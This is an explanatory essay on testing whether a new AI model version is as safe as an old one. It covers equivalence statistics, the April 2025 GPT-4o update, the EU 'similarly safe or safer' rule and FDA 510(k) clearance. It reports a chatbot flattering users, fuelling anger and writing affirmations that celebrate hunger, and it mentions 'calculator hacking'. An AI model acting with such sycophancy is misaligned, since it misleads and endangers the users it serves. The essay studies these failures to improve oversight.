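Suppose the old version passes 40 out of 50 tests and the new one passes 35. A standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.25, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But the 95% confidence interval for the change in pass rate runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 7, so the new version may be much worse. With so few tests, evaluators would often miss even a large difference. If "no significant difference" counted as proof of equivalence, developers would have an incentive to run as few tests as possible.

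The two one-sided tests procedure reverses the burden of proof. Evaluators start by assuming that the versions differ by at least the margin, and need enough evidence to reject that. Let δ (delta) be the margin, which they fix in advance, and let d be the new version's pass rate minus the old one's. One test checks that the new version isn't worse by δ or more, and the other that it isn't better by δ or more. The versions count as equivalent only if both conditions hold:

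(d + δ)/SE > 1.645 and (δ − d)/SE > 1.645

SE is the standard error of d, which measures how much d would vary by chance. For pass rates p_1 and p_2 from n separate tests of each version, it is

SE = √[(p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2))/n]

The threshold of 1.645 keeps the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence at or below 5%. Both conditions are met exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval for d lies between −δ and +δ.

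Suppose the old version passes 82% of tests, the new one passes 81%, and the equivalence margin is 3 percentage points. With 4,000 tests of each version, the standard error of the difference is 0.87 points. The two results are (−1 + 3)/0.87 = 2.3 and (3 + 1)/0.87 = 4.6, so the versions are equivalent within the margin. The table shows the results for other numbers of tests at the same pass rates.

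| Tests of each version | p-value for a difference | 90% interval for the change (points) | Equivalent within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.56 | −3.9 to +1.9 | Not shown |
| 4,000 | 0.25 | −2.4 to +0.4 | Yes |
| 40,000 | 0.0003 | −1.5 to −0.5 | Yes |

Evaluators can't show either a difference or equivalence with 1,000 tests, but with 40,000 they can show that the new version is a little worse and that the change is well within the margin for equivalence.

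Showing equivalence within a narrower margin takes many more tests. If both versions have a true pass rate of 82%, evaluators need about 2,800 tests of each to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 3 percentage points. For a margin of 1 point, they need about 25,000 tests of each.

The right margin depends on how much harm a change could do. A 3-point change on a programming test may not matter, but a 3-point rise in successful network attacks could. For a dangerous ability, only an increase is a concern, so evaluators need to test only whether any increase is smaller than the margin.

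Two versions can also have similar averages but differ on many individual tests. In the example with 4,000 tests, if both versions took the same tests, the new one might fail 440 that the old one passed and pass 400 that the old one failed. Its pass rate would fall by only 1 percentage point, although 21% of the results had changed.

### The old version's longer record

Suppose evaluators look for a harmful behaviour in 30,000 tries of each version and never see it. By the rule of three, either version could have a hit rate as high as 1 in 10,000. But millions of people have also used the old version for months. If they used it 10 billion times without reporting the behaviour, and would have reported one case in 100, its hit rate is probably below 3 in 100 million.

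| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Clean tests | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Uses without a report | 10 billion | None |
| Upper bound on the hit rate | 3 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cases in the next 100 million uses, at that bound | 3 | 10,000 |

The two versions did equally well in the tests and are equivalent within a margin of 1 in 10,000, but the new version could still cause thousands of times as many cases as the old one. Evaluators would need 100 million tries without a case to get the new version's upper bound as low as the old version's.

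The two records differ even more for unlisted behaviours, because users had 10 billion chances to come across something strange in the old version, and nobody has had any with the new one.

### When the old record transfers

A developer might argue that the new version is so similar to the old one that the old record still applies. To see what this requires, imagine giving both versions the same input in every use. Let D be the chance that only one of them shows the harmful behaviour. Whenever the new version shows it, either the old one does too or the two versions disagree, so

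new hit rate ≤ old hit rate + D

The old record is therefore useful only if D is very small. Evaluators can estimate D by giving both versions the same inputs, but 30,000 comparisons without a disagreement show only that D is probably below 1 in 10,000. Tests of the new version alone had already given that limit, so the old version's 10 billion uses add almost no information.

To claim that two versions are equivalent, the developer needs a reason to believe that they behave alike on inputs nobody has compared. Identical parameters are a good reason, but the same model can behave differently when it runs on different software. Williams and colleagues suspect this happened in their replays with GPT-5.4.

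There is less reason to assume that a new version behaves like the old one if it has been trained further, because training changes parameters that the model uses for many kinds of input. A small change in what training rewards can also reverse which replies it encourages. Reinforcement learning scores the model's replies and makes it more likely to write the kind that scored well. The score often combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct and whether users like it.

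Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.3 and 0.9. The main signal starts with 65% of the weight, and two separate changes to training each happen to reduce this by 4 percentage points.

| Training setup | Weight of main signal | Score of candid reply | Score of flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 65% | 0.755 | 0.705 |
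| Either change alone | 61% | 0.727 | 0.717 |
| Both changes | 57% | 0.699 | 0.729 |

Developers who tested each change separately would see training still favour candour. With both changes, it favours flattery.

Model updates often change behaviour. Williams and colleagues found that more than half of the misbehaviours they tracked changed markedly in frequency between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. These were full releases, so minor updates may change less.

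A developer's history of updates can provide some reassurance. Suppose one update in 20 introduces a harmful behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 uses. After 30,000 clean tests of the latest update, the chance that it introduced such a behaviour falls from 5% to about 0.3%. But if the behaviour occurs once in a million uses, the same tests lower the chance only to 4.9%. For such rare behaviours, the developer is relying almost entirely on its record of past updates, which may be incomplete.

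### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how a new version can look fine in tests and still behave badly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company expected a "fairly subtle update" and did not announce it proactively. OpenAI wanted the update to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

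OpenAI also tested the changes together. The results generally looked good in its standard tests, including those of behaviour, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their ratings, preferences and usage. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users.

Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of them explicitly identified sycophancy, the tendency to please users by flattering or agreeing with them. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had no pre-launch test for it. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive results, and it released the update.

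The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

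By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the test measured whether users liked the replies and the new training reward encouraged replies that users liked. A flattering model could do well on both. An equivalence test based on thumbs-up ratings would have had the same weakness. In its first account, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

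The update is good evidence that an old version's record doesn't carry over to a new one. It is weaker evidence that only millions of users can find such a change, since a few testers had already sensed a problem and a modest test for sycophancy might have found it. The cause is also uncertain, though OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that each change may have contributed.

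OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These changes should make a repeat less likely, but a sycophancy test won't detect other problems that nobody has thought to measure.

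### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lets a developer skip some duties for a model if it shows, separately for each "systemic risk", that the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model". Systemic risks include large-scale cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. The chapter covers the most advanced models and is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act.

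A reference model must meet three conditions. First, it must have been on the market before the chapter came out, or have gone through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office. Second, the developer must know enough about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. Under the code, this is assumed for the developer's own models. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

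The new model must then meet three further conditions:

1. After looking for risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. On relevant, state-of-the-art "light-weight benchmarks" of general and risk-specific capabilities, all its scores are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
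3. There are no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe it has materially increased.

The developer must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information, but the chapter doesn't give a number for that margin or for a negligible margin of error.

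The second condition is a one-sided comparison like the one for dangerous abilities, but it covers only capabilities. Sycophancy is a tendency rather than a capability, so the benchmarks could have missed the change in GPT-4o. The third condition covers only known differences. Scores also depend on effort, and newer models tend to gain more from large budgets, so two models could match on a lightweight benchmark but differ when a determined user uses a larger budget.

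The code requires developers to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours in their own evaluations, and the similarity rule doesn't exempt them from this. But under that rule they don't need independent outside evaluators before release, and don't have to give such evaluators free access afterwards, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. This removes some of the new testers most likely to notice an unexpected difference. Developers also don't have to publish a summary of their report on the model. If the model qualifies under the rule for every risk they have identified, they can skip the six-monthly updates to that report.

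The rule makes most sense for models that a developer trains together. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, uses the example of Anthropic releasing its large, medium and small models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, at the same time. If the developer shows that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it needs to do little extra work on them. This is a sensible way to save effort if the smaller models are less capable at everything relevant. But Opus would be as new as the others, so it would have no long record of use to transfer to them, and the code doesn't require a reference model to have one.

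If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. People could keep using the newer model during that time. At a million uses a day, a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 uses would occur about 18,000 times in six months.

Under a separate provision, a developer that deliberately changes a model already on the market must finish a new full assessment before releasing it if the change would materially undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. Further training can be such a change, but the developer has to recognise that it matters, and OpenAI thought its GPT-4o update was subtle.

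### Substantial equivalence in medical devices

The phrase "substantial equivalence" comes from US medical device law. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can sell a new device after showing that it is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. About 98% of devices that need review before sale take this route, according to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*.

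The US Food and Drug Administration's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* sets out the requirements for showing that a new medical device is substantially equivalent to a legally marketed one, called the predicate. Both devices must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and there must be evidence that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

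The FDA recognises that a predicate's record has limits. Its guidance gives the example of a surgical device that doctors have used only on external injuries. If a manufacturer wants to sell a similar device for use inside the body, regulators may learn little about the risk of infection from the old device, so the new one may need its own assessment. In practice, the FDA rarely rejects a device because its technology raises different questions.

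The procedure requires little evidence about unknown properties. According to the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications* (2018), submissions don't usually include clinical data, and a purely theoretical risk generally doesn't count as a "probable risk". The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) criticised the procedure because in practice it generally doesn't require evidence of safety or effectiveness. A device that is as safe as its predicate is safe only if the predicate was, and some predicates were on sale before the current rules began in 1976. Shapiro nevertheless defends the procedure as the right approach for most devices, and the FDA says that safety and effectiveness underlie every decision.

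The approach suits AI models less well. A scalpel has a narrow purpose, and an engineer can list what has changed in its materials and design. A chatbot is meant to handle almost anything people might type, and a list of changes to its training doesn't show which behaviours have changed. For example, OpenAI knew what it had changed in GPT-4o but did not foresee the result.

Small losses can add up when each new version is compared only with the previous one. A device cleared through 510(k) can become the predicate for the next device. If an AI developer did the same, ten updates could each lower a pass rate by 2 points, within a 3-point margin, and leave the last version 20 points worse than the first. The EU code seems to limit such chains by requiring that a newer reference model has completed the full assessment. Developers can also prevent this drift by comparing every version with the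 same early one.

### How to word the claim

A defensible claim of equivalence specifies what the developer compared, how, and what it left out. The table gives an invented example in which version B of a chatbot would replace version A.

| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Tested behaviours | The developer compared programming ability, network attacks and 12 listed kinds of misbehaviour. |
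| Margin | On 4,000 programming tests, B's pass rate was between 2.4 points lower and 0.4 points higher than A's (90% interval), within the 3-point margin. In 600 attempted network attacks by each version, A succeeded 30 times and B 27 times. B's success rate is at most 1.5 points higher (95% upper bound), within the 2-point margin. |
| Elicitation | In the network tests, both versions had the same tools, had further training to remove refusals, and could use up to 10 million tokens per attempt. |
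| Traffic replayed | The developer replayed 300,000 random conversations from the past month with B and found no case of the 12 kinds of misbehaviour. If the graders miss at most half of cases, the rate of each kind in similar conversations is probably below 2 in 100,000 replies. |
| Not compared | The comparison left out file attachments, business customers' conversations, behaviour over several new replies, and anything not listed above. The claim does not apply to these, and A's record of use is not evidence that B is safe in them. |
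| What would void it | The developer will withdraw the claim if any listed misbehaviour occurs in more than 2 in 100,000 replies, if better tools raise B's success in network attacks more than 2 points above A's, or if A turns out to have a serious problem that nobody had noticed. |

The omissions can be large. Besides conversations with attachments, Williams and colleagues had to leave out temporary chats and all traffic from OpenAI's employees, enterprise customers, API and coding agent, Codex. Their results are therefore little evidence of how the models behave in products that other companies build on them.

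The developer should choose the behaviours and margins before testing and report every result. If it tested 20 behaviours independently and the versions differed by exactly the margin on all of them, there would be a 64% chance of wrongly finding them equivalent on at least one. A developer that published only the successful comparisons could make a changed model look unchanged.

It should also decide in advance what would void the claim. The European Commission chapter similarly requires a developer's report to describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for acceptable risk would no longer hold. An outsider can then check the claim against new evidence without arguing about whether the evidence matters.

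A claim like the one in the table could justify reusing the old version's assessment of programming ability and network attacks, but it wouldn't justify switching everyone to the new version on the same day, because the new version has no record of use yet.
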